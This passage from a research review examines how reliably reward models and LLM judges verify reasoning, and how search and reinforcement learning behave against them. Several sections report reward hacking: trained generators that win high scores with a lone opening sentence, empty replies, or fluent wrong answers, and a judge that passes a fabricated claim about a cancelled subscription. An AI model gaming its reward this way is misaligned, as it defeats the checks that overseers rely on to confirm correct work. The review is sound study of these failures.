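Their example of repetition is weaker evidence against the PRM than it sounds. The problem is to find how many "daps" equal 42 "baps", given two conversion rates. The solution correctly reaches 40, and the PRM gives the step that states the answer 0.92. The remaining steps say that the solution is finished and repeat the answer several times, and most of them score about 0.9. This PRM estimates the chance of ending in a right answer, so a high score for harmless filler after a right answer is accurate. Another printed solution also reaches the right answer, 1600, and then restates it. In both cases the filler wasted computation without changing the result.

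The very short solutions are evidence that this PRM does not generally give higher scores to longer solutions. If it did, a search that maximised its scores should have produced long ones. A short solution can still be fluent, such as the one-step "The two changes cancel, so the price is 50 euros".

Search also produced somewhat shorter solutions in the trial by Cinquin and colleagues. Solutions averaged 9.2 steps with beam search and 8.8 with Monte Carlo tree search, compared with 9.7 for independent solutions. The same PRM chose the longest solutions in Zheng and colleagues' test. The two results are compatible because that test included deliberately padded versions of each step, which an ordinary generator seldom writes. A bias that appears in a controlled edit may therefore have little effect in a search unless the generator produces the text that triggers it.

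Chen and colleagues report the most direct case of wording that misled a search, in a method they compared with tree search. The generator repeatedly revises its program, and the highest-scoring revision goes to the next round. CodeLlama-13B often did not follow the instruction to return a program, and instead copied the old one and added explanations and correction steps in ordinary language. These additions usually shared words with the problem and raised the verifier's score, but the result would no longer run.

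When the same model was the verifier, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 10.2%, compared with 39.7% for best-of-N. Scoring programs that failed to run as zero and showing the verifier the results of the others raised accuracy to 42.2%. The search clearly moved towards explanatory text and away from working solutions. However, the verifier was weak, and its score was only the probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the program was correct. Nobody tested whether the overlap in wording, the explanation or the added length had raised the score.

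Dalal and colleagues traced 25 questions on which a single path was right but a perplexity-guided beam of width 4 was wrong. The wrong path consistently had lower perplexity than the right one, which they present as evidence that the search prefers paths that look better but are worse. But a search that selects for low perplexity will usually end with a low-perplexity path, whether it is right or wrong. They would also need to examine the questions on which the wider search corrected a mistake. If the paths it chose there had equally low perplexity, the pattern would not explain why the search failed.

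For each question, Li and colleagues took the highest-scoring wrong solution and counted how many of the sampled solutions gave the same answer. The count was below five for most questions, and common wrong answers rarely received the highest score. They suggest that reward models handle unusual solutions badly because few appeared in the training data. In line with this, raising the temperature, which makes the generator's output more varied, lowered best-of-N accuracy even at settings where voting accuracy and coverage held steady.

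Part of this pattern arises because some questions have few wrong solutions. If a generator solves a question 28 times out of 32, only four solutions are wrong, so the highest-scoring wrong one must have a rare answer. It would be fairer to compare the highest-scoring wrong solution with a randomly chosen wrong solution to the same question.

If the pattern holds up in that comparison, it is evidence about which mistakes are dangerous. A common misconception such as "the two changes cancel" should produce the same wrong answer repeatedly, but the wrong answers that won were rare. The pattern would also be hard to explain by a preference for whatever the generator finds most familiar. But a rare answer can still end a fluent solution, and whether these did can't be determined from answer counts.

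## What happens when a model is trained to please the verifier

Best-of-N and tree search can only select from what the generator writes. Reinforcement learning uses the verifier's score as a reward to change the generator, so that it writes more of whatever scored well. After many rounds, the generator may mostly write text that it would almost never have produced before training. If only such text triggers a fault in the verifier, a search over samples from the original generator will rarely reveal the fault.

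### How far each method moves the generator

The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely a text has become, averaged over the texts that the changed system produces. Its unit is the nat.

Best-of-N cannot make any text more than N times as likely, because the text has only N chances to appear. The KL divergence is therefore at most log N. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves a slightly tighter limit:

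log N − (N − 1)/N

The KL divergence between best-of-N output and the model's own distribution is at most about 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 3.2 for N = 64. Suppose a text that exploits a fault in the verifier has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a sample. Best-of-64 will return it at most 64 times in a million. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and can gradually make the text more likely, by first favouring texts that share only part of the feature the verifier overrates.

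Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps when nothing restrains it. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured the divergence in generators trained to satisfy an LLM judge. When the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers had risen 30% of the way from its starting level to 100%, the divergence was 5 to 7 nats in one setting and 14 to 16 in another. By the formula above, best-of-N would need about 400 samples to reach 5 nats and about 20 million to reach 15.8.

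Those equivalents exaggerate the difference because reinforcement learning also changes the generator in ways that do not affect the score. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how strongly two methods optimize.

### The law of over-optimization

To avoid the cost of collecting human judgements, Gao and colleagues let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. It labelled the comparisons on which they trained smaller reward models. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model and tracked the gold score *R*. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the results:

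Best-of-N: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

The constant *α* sets the initial gain and *β* sets how quickly it wears off. The best-of-N curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), and the reinforcement learning curve at *d* = *e*<sup>*α*/*β* − 1</sup>. If *α* were 1 and *β* were 0.2, the best-of-N curve would peak at *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using pools of up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for pools of up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller *β*.

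Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to text that differs from the reward model's training data. Bell-shaped noise alone would not make the score fall. For example, a reward model trained on data where longer answers were always better may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. For the same reason, a preference for fluent text could do more harm in training than in search.

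Later work extended the law, but mostly for general responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and pools of up to 8,192 responses. They found that the highest achievable gain grows with the square root of log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, so squaring *M* raises the theoretical maximum by only about 40%. They left tests with policy training to future work.

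The studies of reasoning verifiers below do not fit Gao and colleagues' formula to their results, so it remains unclear whether the formula holds for reasoning verifiers. Some of the curves in these studies do not even rise at first.

### Two process reward models, two failures

Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME24, the 30 problems from a difficult 2024 mathematics competition. The PRM's score was the only reward. Their training method, GRPO, has the model write several solutions to each problem and makes those with above-average scores more likely.

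With a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 during training, but accuracy peaked at only 3% to 4%. Tiwari and colleagues describe the solutions as elaborate but flawed.

With Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model now answered with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mistake, and this PRM scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step, so writing more could lower the score but not raise it. In the price example, "Let's work out the price step by step" would score at least as high as a solution that continued with "50 × 1.2 = 60" and "60 × 0.8 = 48".

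A preference for fluent explanations could explain why one verifier rewarded elaborate wrong text, but not why the other rewarded saying nothing. Best-of-N would rarely reveal the second fault, because a generator asked to solve a problem usually writes more than an opening sentence. A stronger search might reveal it, since Snell and colleagues' searches produced some solutions only one or two steps long.

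### What the rewording test measures

To find out whether the Skywork PRM was rewarding style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems, from the 2025 competition, while trying to preserve the mathematics. The average scores were:

| Solutions | PRM score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then reworded | 0.472 |

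Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this share to style.

In their edit tests, rewording ordinary solutions lowered the larger Skywork PRM's score by only 0.02 on average. The much bigger drop here suggests that the model had learned in training to use particular wordings that the PRM scores too highly and that ordinary solutions seldom contain. This would explain how style can have little effect on a PRM's scores in an edit test and still be rewarded in training. But the two tests used different PRMs and different problems. Rewording the untrained model's solutions to the 2025 problems would have given a better comparison.

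The 43% could overstate the effect of style, because rewording may have dropped a step or blurred an argument, and text trained to score highly may lose some of its score after almost any change. It could also understate the effect, because the reworded solutions were presumably still fluent, so the test would attribute a general preference for fluency to content. The remaining 57% is not evidence of better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero.

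The choice of problems also limits what we can conclude from the training runs. The small model solved almost none of the problems, so even a perfect verifier would have had few correct solutions to reward. A run with rewards based on the true answers would have shown how much this model could learn.

### Training that helps before it fails

Training on a PRM's scores can improve accuracy when the problems are easier. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used about 8,000 problems from MATH and a PRM trained on Lightman and colleagues' human step labels. The table gives the average accuracy of each model's best saved version on five sets of competition-level problems.

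| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 33.5% | 39.5% |
| PRM only | 40.3% | 49.3% |
| True answers only | 40.6% | 48.3% |
| PRM, plus true answers for a tenth of the problems | 43.3% | 53.3% |

Training with the PRM alone worked about as well as training with the true answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve 61% of MATH500 before training, so it produced plenty of correct solutions to reinforce. This probably explains much of why the results differ from those of Tiwari and colleagues' runs.

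The result also depended on how the training used the scores. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of its own reward and all later rewards. Steps that planned a solution scored well, so under this rule the model learned to plan without solving anything, and the run collapsed at training step 25. Cheng and colleagues instead found the lowest-scoring step in each solution, credited that step and every earlier one with its score, and gave later steps no credit. This kept training stable for more than 200 steps.

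At step 270, however, the PRM's score rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to give empty or irrelevant replies, much as Tiwari and colleagues' model did with the Qwen PRM. Cheng and colleagues point out that their PRM scores each step without access to later ones, so its score for a harmless opening cannot reflect whether the rest of the reply solves the problem. Every run that used only the PRM failed in this way.

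Supplying true answers for 800 of the problems prevented the failure in the main runs. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's reward in a similar run, training collapsed at step 365, after the model began to write long, repetitive solutions with correct answers.

Adding a PRM to training with true answers does not always help. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* used the PRM's scores only when every sampled answer to a problem was wrong, and only one of the PRMs tested clearly improved on training with true answers alone. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) consider optimizing a PRM's score directly to be unstable, and use the PRM only to select which solutions to train on.

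### Training against a judge

Wang used LLM judges as the reward on GSM8K's grade-school problems. Each judge saw the problem and the solution, and the reward came from the probabilities it gave to answering "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct. These are some of the results on 200 new problems after 150 training steps:

| Generator | Judge | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
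|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

None of the 12 pairings of generator and judge produced a detectable gain in accuracy. Wang repeated the training with true answers as the reward, a control that Tiwari and colleagues' experiment lacked. This raised the larger generator's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, so the judges had caused its earlier lack of progress. The smaller generator did not clearly improve even with true answers.

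Wang also had 220 of the accepted wrong answers read individually. They were fluent and confident, and the most common first error was a wrong plan (127 answers), followed by an arithmetic slip (54). The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one answer in which the generator correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then gave the total as 31.

These examples fit the fluency hypothesis, but they do not show that fluency caused the judges' errors. Small models often write fluent wrong answers without such training, and Wang did not vary the wording. A preference for long explanations does not explain the judges' errors, because the accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones for every judge except one, for which the lengths were about equal.

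Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own verdicts, using a format that suppressed its reasoning. Its acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Judges not used in training were misled too. Gemma-3-12B's acceptance of the wrong answers rose from 76% to 92%, so training had found mistakes that several judges miss, not just a quirk of one. Qwen's accepted wrong answers became shorter on average. When Zhou used Gemma as both generator and judge, three of five runs showed the same inflation, but the outputs became longer.

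Some faults are common enough that selecting among a model's outputs finds them, even without training the model. Zhou had a judge choose among 16 programs for each of 120 coding tasks. The judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points with one program per task and by 59 points with 16, although the chosen programs were correct about as often (27% and 29%, respectively).

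### Stronger verifiers

Within each model family that Wang tested, the larger judge accepted fewer of the wrong answers that training produced. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters that gave scores without reasoning first. Generators trained with larger judges peaked higher and declined later, but every generator eventually did badly according to a stronger judge.

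Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a larger benefit from a better verifier in medicine and science. Their verifiers checked each response against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, they measured the share of criteria newly marked as met that a panel of three stronger judges unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

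Even then, the training did not improve the answers overall. Judges who saw the criteria preferred the trained model, but judges who did not see them preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. The criteria were also at fault, because they mostly rewarded answers for including things.

A verifier can be accurate on a fixed test set and still fail when a model is trained against it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) studied verifiers that compare an answer with the known correct one, which is easier than judging an answer without it. Fine-tuning one of these verifiers improved its accuracy on the test set. But after about 450 rounds of reinforcement learning, the reward it gave rose sharply while the reward according to GPT-4o did not, and the generator's accuracy later collapsed. Most of the outputs that exploited the verifier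 contained no reasoning.

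## Trials of step-level and formal checking

When a verifier passes fluent but wrong solutions, an obvious remedy is to make it check every step. Some methods still rely entirely on a learned score for each step, while others use a program to reject faulty steps, so less depends on the learned model.

### Step labels against outcome labels

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that step labels and outcome labels led to similar final-answer accuracy on grade-school problems. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues compared the two on harder problems, using a process reward model (PRM) and an outcome reward model, both fine-tuned from GPT-4. Choosing from as many as 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. The outcome model did only slightly better than majority voting, and the PRM's lead widened as the number of solutions grew. On science and mathematics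 exams too recent to be in GPT-4's training data, with 100 solutions per problem, the PRM scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and voting 61.3%.

The two verifiers were trained on different solutions. But in a smaller trial by Lightman and colleagues that used identical solutions, verifiers trained on step labels still did better, even when the same large PRM supplied both the step labels and the whole-solution labels. So the advantage can't be due only to outcome labels that mark flawed reasoning as correct when it happens to reach the right answer. Another likely reason is that a step label shows where the mistake is.

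The advantage of PRMs over outcome models has not held in every trial. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, trained both kinds of model under one protocol. One version of each output a score directly, and the other wrote out its reasoning first. In mathematics, with human step labels, the direct PRM beat the direct outcome model. Across 14 subjects, with step labels from a language model, the two were about equal. On those subjects, the PRM that wrote out its reasoning did poorly, while the outcome model that wrote out its reasoning was the most reliable of the four.

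Lee and colleagues blame noisy step labels and the length of the solutions, since every extra step is another chance to reject a correct solution. Their PRMs also handle self-correction badly. If a solution to the price problem contains the error "the two changes cancel" but then corrects it by applying the 20% fall to 60 euros to get 48, a PRM that scores a solution by its worst step will still give it a low score.

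### Finding the first wrong step

A verifier trained only on outcomes is much worse at locating mistakes than one trained on step labels. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained a model on final-answer labels and added penalties that push its score at every token towards its final score. The model's average F1 on *ProcessBench* was 44.9, the best among the outcome-trained models compared. Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on step labels, scored 73.5. The underlying models also differ, so the labels may not account for the whole gap.

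Nikulkov also tested ordinary reward models on half-finished chat responses. The models picked the better of two complete responses 84% to 94% of the time, but only 48% to 60% of the time when they saw just the first half of each. A search that uses such a model to prune partial paths may prune almost at random. With the added penalties, the largest model reached 88.9% on half-finished responses.

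Even good PRMs miss many errors on hard problems. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists results for eleven earlier PRMs. On Omni-MATH's olympiad problems, Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM located the first error in 14.0% of faulty solutions and passed 41.9% of correct ones. Zhang and colleagues' PRM did much better, passing 83.0% of correct solutions, but it still located the first error in only 55.2% of faulty ones.

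Gemini 3.1, a recent general-purpose model, did better on an easier test in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026). It classified 94.1% of steps correctly in 100 computer-generated symbolic solutions, but found the first unsupported step only 82.5% of the time. Some drop is unavoidable, because finding the first error also requires judging every earlier step correctly. If its errors were independent, a model with 94.1% accuracy per step would judge four steps in a row correctly 78% of the time.

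Most of this evidence comes from mathematics. *LSR-Ben* (2026) extends step-level testing to science and logic, and records the type of each error and why the step is wrong.

### Training against an adversary

A PRM trained on a fixed collection of mistakes may miss new ones. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), Juneja, Nathani and Wang therefore trained a PRM against a generator that learns to fool it. The generator takes a correct step from a MATH solution and rewrites it, and the PRM judges the result. A rule-based program compares the rewritten step with the original to decide whether it is actually wrong. The payoffs are:

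| Rewritten step | PRM accepts it | PRM rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Generator +1, PRM −1 | Generator 0, PRM +1 |
| Still correct | Generator −1, PRM +1 | Generator −1, PRM −1 |

The generator gets a reward only when it writes a wrong step that the process reward model (PRM) accepts. Training alternates between the two models. Half of the PRM's examples are original correct steps, so it can't succeed by rejecting every step. The other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM can still detect the kinds of errors that earlier versions produced.

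In one problem, a die changes after the first roll depending on whether the result was odd or even. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later it misread the rule for changing the die. By training step 3,000, it worked out both cases correctly but gave them equal weight, although an odd roll has a probability of only 1/3, and so got 1/4 instead of 2/9. The arithmetic in that reasoning step is correct, so this is the kind of mistake a fluent wrong path might contain.

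The program also requires a rewritten step to be similar to the original and between half and twice its length. This should make length and polish poor guides to correctness in the training data, though Juneja and colleagues did not test whether the finished PRM scores longer or more polished steps higher.

The paper reports that its process reward model (PRM) gives a gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest earlier PRM when guiding four different solvers, but its results table shows an average gain of about 2.3 points across the five benchmarks. The gain was about 5 points on OlympiadBench, while accuracy fell by almost a point on MATH500, the benchmark closest to the training data. Training took 72 GPU hours, compared with 60 for the earlier PRM.

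The PRM caught some well-written mistakes. In a problem about a gecko's shortest path around a room, a 120-billion-parameter solver set out a clear coordinate system but put the gecko on the wrong wall, and the PRM flagged the step. But it repeatedly failed to flag theorems applied where their conditions did not hold. For example, it passed a solution that used the alternating series test on a series whose signs do not alternate from term to term. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator was too weak to produce such mistakes. If so, the method protects only against errors the generator can produce.

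### Verifiers that write out their checks

A verifier can also reason in writing before it gives a verdict. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each problem and then check each one up to 50 times. In each check, the model restated the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, then looked for errors. When the top solutions had similar scores but different answers, the model compared them in pairs.

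| Problems | Single solution | Majority vote of 200 | Written checks of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one exam | 1 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| MATH | 426 of 500 | 460 of 500 | 467 of 500 |
| LiveBench Math | 104 of 200 | 118 of 200 | 135 of 200 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 63 of 140 | 75 of 140 | 97 of 140 |

On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the same wrong answer and only one was right. The correct solution passed 98% of its checks, while the common wrong answer scored 36%. Without the pairwise comparisons, however, written checks got 457 MATH problems right, slightly fewer than voting did.

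Restating the solution reduced the verifier's errors only slightly on MATH. With the restatement, the verifier rejected 14% of correct solutions and accepted 17% of wrong ones, compared with 16% and 18% without it. On AIME problems, the rates fell more, from 11% and 12% to 7% for both, but that test used only six questions.

Checking the parts of a solution in separate conversations raised both error rates on MATH, to 19% and 23%. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that written checks of whole solutions worked better than written step-by-step verdicts. If one flagged step is enough to reject a solution, false alarms add up across its steps. GPT-4.1 wrongly faulted 11% of valid steps in Mittal and Arike's single-step test. If it checked a correct 13-step solution one step at a time, and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one step 78% of the time.

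The full procedure cost about $650 per question at the prices of the time. Discarding weak candidates after ten checks reduced this to $200, and using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash as the verifier reduced it to $12. The $12 version kept much of the gain on AIME (7 of 15 problems) but fell below majority voting on MATH.

Zhao and colleagues found that selection became more accurate as the pool grew, even when they counted only questions with at least one right answer in the pool. They attribute this to larger pools containing better-written correct solutions, which are easier to verify. That may be part of the reason, but a larger pool also contains more correct solutions, each with its own chance of a high score, so best-of-N can improve even if writing quality has no effect.

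Training can make written verification cheaper. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, used reinforcement learning to reward small Qwen2.5 models for correctly judging their own solutions, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones in each batch. They then measured how accurately the models judged another model's solutions:

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to verify |
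|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not make a model a better verifier. That fits the two smaller models, but the largest improved almost as much at verifying when trained to solve problems as when trained to verify. Training to verify also helped the 7-billion-parameter model solve problems. It did about as well as the version trained to solve them (38.4% against 38.9%) while writing about a quarter as much text. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right, so the model could earn it without finding the faulty step.

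### A complete check that missed an invented claim

A written check can cover every step and still pass something false. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this on a simulated customer-support desk. A script produced correct runs, in which an agent looks up an order, checks whether a refund is due and replies to the customer. A program then inserted one fault into a run, so the right verdict was always known.

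A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, prompted to check each step, flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. It flagged none of the 100 correct runs, but flagged 33 of them when given only the request and the reply.

But the judge missed 41 of 50 invented claims in the final reply. In one run, the invented claim was that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, although the record contained no subscription. The judge went through all six steps, marked the procedure as followed, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. Of the four invented sentences used, it caught one, an apology with a voucher, in all 8 of its runs, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 runs.

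By a keyword count, the judge discussed the reply in 39 of the 41 cases it missed, and in 11 it named the invented sentence and accepted it. Mohammadi did not compare fluent and clumsy versions of the claims, so we can't tell whether wording played a part. The result also rests on only four sentences and one fairly small model. It does show that a judge's account of having checked every step is poor evidence that it compared every claim with the record.

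### Checking arithmetic and units first

Zi and colleagues' system uses a program to do some of the checking. The generator must write each step as a structured record that names an operation, the earlier quantities it uses, and the result with its unit. The program checks the format, repeats the calculation and compares the units. The search discards any step that fails, and a PRM ranks the rest by how much sense they make for the problem.

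In the price example, the program would reject "60 × 0.8 = 49". It would pass a step that takes 20% of 50 euros and subtracts those 10 euros from 60, because the arithmetic and units are right. The step's only error is that it uses the old price instead of the new one, and this still has to be caught by the PRM.

To train the process reward model (PRM) on wrong steps that pass every symbolic check, Zi and colleagues take a correct step and replace its formula with another, or one of its quantities with another that has the same unit. A program then recalculates the result to match. Training pushes the PRM to score the correct step at least 0.5 higher than the altered one. Both steps are records in the same format, so the PRM can't tell them apart by how polished the prose is.

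The combined system had an average F1 of 74.2 on *ProcessBench*, only slightly above the 73.5 of Zhang and colleagues' PRM. Without the symbolic filter, the score fell to 68.8. Part of that drop is expected, because the system's own PRM was trained on wrong steps with correct arithmetic, so its training did little to teach it to catch calculation errors.

The system did better at choosing among eight solutions, averaging 51.5% over six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 46.8% for Zhang and colleagues' PRM and 48.1% for majority voting. Nearly half of the gain over the other PRM came from one set, the AMC competition problems. In a beam search of width 8, the filter reduced the number of steps the PRM had to score by 28%, and accuracy on MATH rose from 81.0% to 82.6%. Widening the beam to 11 cancelled the reduction in computation and raised accuracy to 83.8%.

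The symbolic checks depend on a small language model correctly extracting the known quantities and their units from the question before the reasoning starts. In validation, it captured all of them 95.2% of the time. If it wrongly records the price as 40 euros, every later step can pass the checks and the answer will still be wrong.

### Jumping back to the cause of a conflict

A checker can also tell the search which decision to change. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, adapted a method from classical puzzle solvers for this purpose. A language model proposes one decision at a time, and a checker responds in one of three ways. It can pass the decision, return "unknown", or reject it and name a conflict. A conflict is a set of decisions that cannot all appear in any valid solution. The search then does the following:

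1. It stores the conflict and skips any later path that contains the same combination, without calling the checker again.
2. It goes back to the most recent decision in the conflict and tries an alternative there, skipping any later decisions that played no part.
3. If the checker returns "unknown", it keeps the decision for now but stores no conflict.

Song and colleagues illustrate this with the Game24 puzzle for the numbers 1, 3, 4 and 6. The model starts with 1 + 3 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 6. It then adds 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 10 = 14, which is not 24. An ordinary search would revise the last addition, then the one before it. The checker instead tries every way of combining 4, 4 and 6, finds that none makes 24, and identifies the first addition as the conflict. The search then goes straight back to the start and can find 6 ÷ (1 − 3/4) = 24.

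The first addition cannot lead to a solution, but its arithmetic is correct, so a PRM that checks only the correctness of steps should give it a high score. A value model is meant to detect this problem, but it can only estimate whether a solution is still reachable, while the checker proves that none is.

Under six conditions, Song and colleagues prove that the search never discards a valid solution and finds one if any exists:

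- Every stored conflict is genuine.
- The number of choices and the length of solutions are finite.
- The language model eventually proposes every legal option.
- The checker never rejects the beginning of a valid solution.
- The final check accepts exactly the valid solutions.
- The budget does not run out first.

These conditions rule out false pruning, the error that caused the harm in Phua and colleagues' logic puzzles. This guarantee does not cover the trials with language models, which allowed only 32 checker calls per problem.

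In those trials, Song and colleagues compared CORE with Tree of Thoughts, an established method that searches over partial solutions proposed by a language model. The table shows success rates with Qwen2.5-7B:

| Problems | Tree of Thoughts | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.0% | 83.8% |
| MATH500 | 55.4% | 58.6% |
| Game24 | 88.0% | 92.0% |
| Block-stacking plans | 67.0% | 73.0% |
| Programming | 70.1% | 72.0% |
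| Average | 72.5% | 75.9% |

CORE needed 10.9 checker calls per problem instead of 18.6, and about a third less generated text. With the newer Qwen3-8B, it averaged 84.2%, compared with 81.8%. Much of the accuracy gain did not depend on proof, since replacing the proven conflicts with unproven guesses lowered the Qwen2.5 average only to 74.9%, though it raised the number of calls to 14.3.

The puzzle and planning results are the most convincing, because a program can test those solutions without knowing the answer. On GSM8K and MATH500, the final check compares the solution's answer with the dataset's correct answer. As Song and colleagues describe it, the algorithm keeps searching when the final check rejects a solution. If the trials worked that way, the search benefited from correct answers that a real user could not supply.

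CORE also offers little protection against the false premise "the two changes cancel". On GSM8K, its checker tests equations and returns "unknown" for statements in words that it can't check mechanically, so the search would keep the premise and build on it.

### Proof checkers inside the search

A formal language leaves fewer steps unchecked. In *VerMCTS*, Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues (2024) had a 34-billion-parameter code model write programs together with proofs that they work, in the languages Dafny and Coq. A Monte Carlo tree search extends a program piece by piece, and a proof checker, with no learned verifier involved, tests each piece as soon as it can. The search adds a piece to the tree with the highest possible score if it passes. Otherwise, it leaves the piece out and lowers the score of the point it came from.

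On 15 problems, this raised the average success rate within a 5,000-token budget by more than 30 percentage points compared with repeatedly writing whole programs. In Coq, writing whole programs never succeeded within that budget.

The search can safely discard a partial program that fails the check, because no continuation can repair it. A partial program that passes may still have no workable ending, which is why Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe the score as an upper bound on a path's true value. The search can waste time on such a path, but it can't submit a program that fails the checker.

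The model could still submit a valid proof of the wrong statement. To catch this, the researchers wrote a second statement for each problem, which the model never saw, and tried to prove it from the model's result. If the model had proved something else, this second proof failed.

That safeguard requires someone to state the question formally. In the price problem, 50 × 1.2 × 0.8 = 48 and 50 × (1 + 0.2 − 0.2) = 50 are both true, so a proof checker would accept a proof of either. Only the first equation describes a price that rises by 20% and then falls by 20%, and the checker cannot determine which equation matches the question.

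## Trials of combining verifiers and relying on them less

Adding a second verifier helps only if it fails on different solutions from the first. Suppose two verifiers each accept 20% of wrong solutions, and a system submits only what both accept. If their errors are independent, 4% of wrong solutions get through, but if both accept the same wrong solutions, 20% still do.

### When extra judges lower precision

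Iyengar analysed systems that show each candidate to several judges and accept it if most of them do. As the panel grows, it accepts nearly every candidate that more than half of judges would accept and rejects nearly all the others. Majority voting can therefore raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers that most judges would accept, as well as that of right ones.

Let *T*<sub>1</sub> and *F*<sub>1</sub> be the shares of right and wrong answers that a single judge accepts, and *T*<sub>k</sub> and *F*<sub>k</sub> the shares that a majority of *k* judges accepts. The panel lowers the precision ceiling, the most that repeated sampling can achieve with a faulty verifier, exactly when

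*F*<sub>k</sub>/*F*<sub>1</sub> > *T*<sub>k</sub>/*T*<sub>1</sub>

That is, voting does harm when it multiplies false acceptances by more than true ones.

In Iyengar's example, the generator is right 40% of the time, and every judge accepts the same 90% of right answers. Of the wrong answers, 40% are easy to catch, and a judge has a 5% chance of accepting each one. The other 60% are convincing, and a judge has a 75% chance of accepting each one. A single judge therefore accepts 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 47% of wrong answers. A very large panel rejects all the easy ones and accepts all the convincing ones, so it accepts 60%. The panel still accepts 90% of right answers, so the ceiling falls from 0.561 to 0.500. With three judges, it is already down to 0.54.

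The harm comes from wrong answers that fool most judges. If every wrong answer instead had the same 47% chance of fooling each judge, a large panel would reject them all. But a rise in false acceptances doesn't always lower the ceiling. If each right answer convinced 60% of judges, a large panel would accept all the right answers, and the ceiling would rise from 0.460 to 0.526.

Iyengar then tested the condition on published verdicts from eight language-model judges, sending each call to a randomly chosen judge. The table compares the majority verdict from nine calls with the verdict from a single call on MATH500 and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

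| Effect of nine calls instead of one | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of right answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Average precision ceiling | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.57 → 0.64 |
| Success rate with 4 to 64 candidates | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

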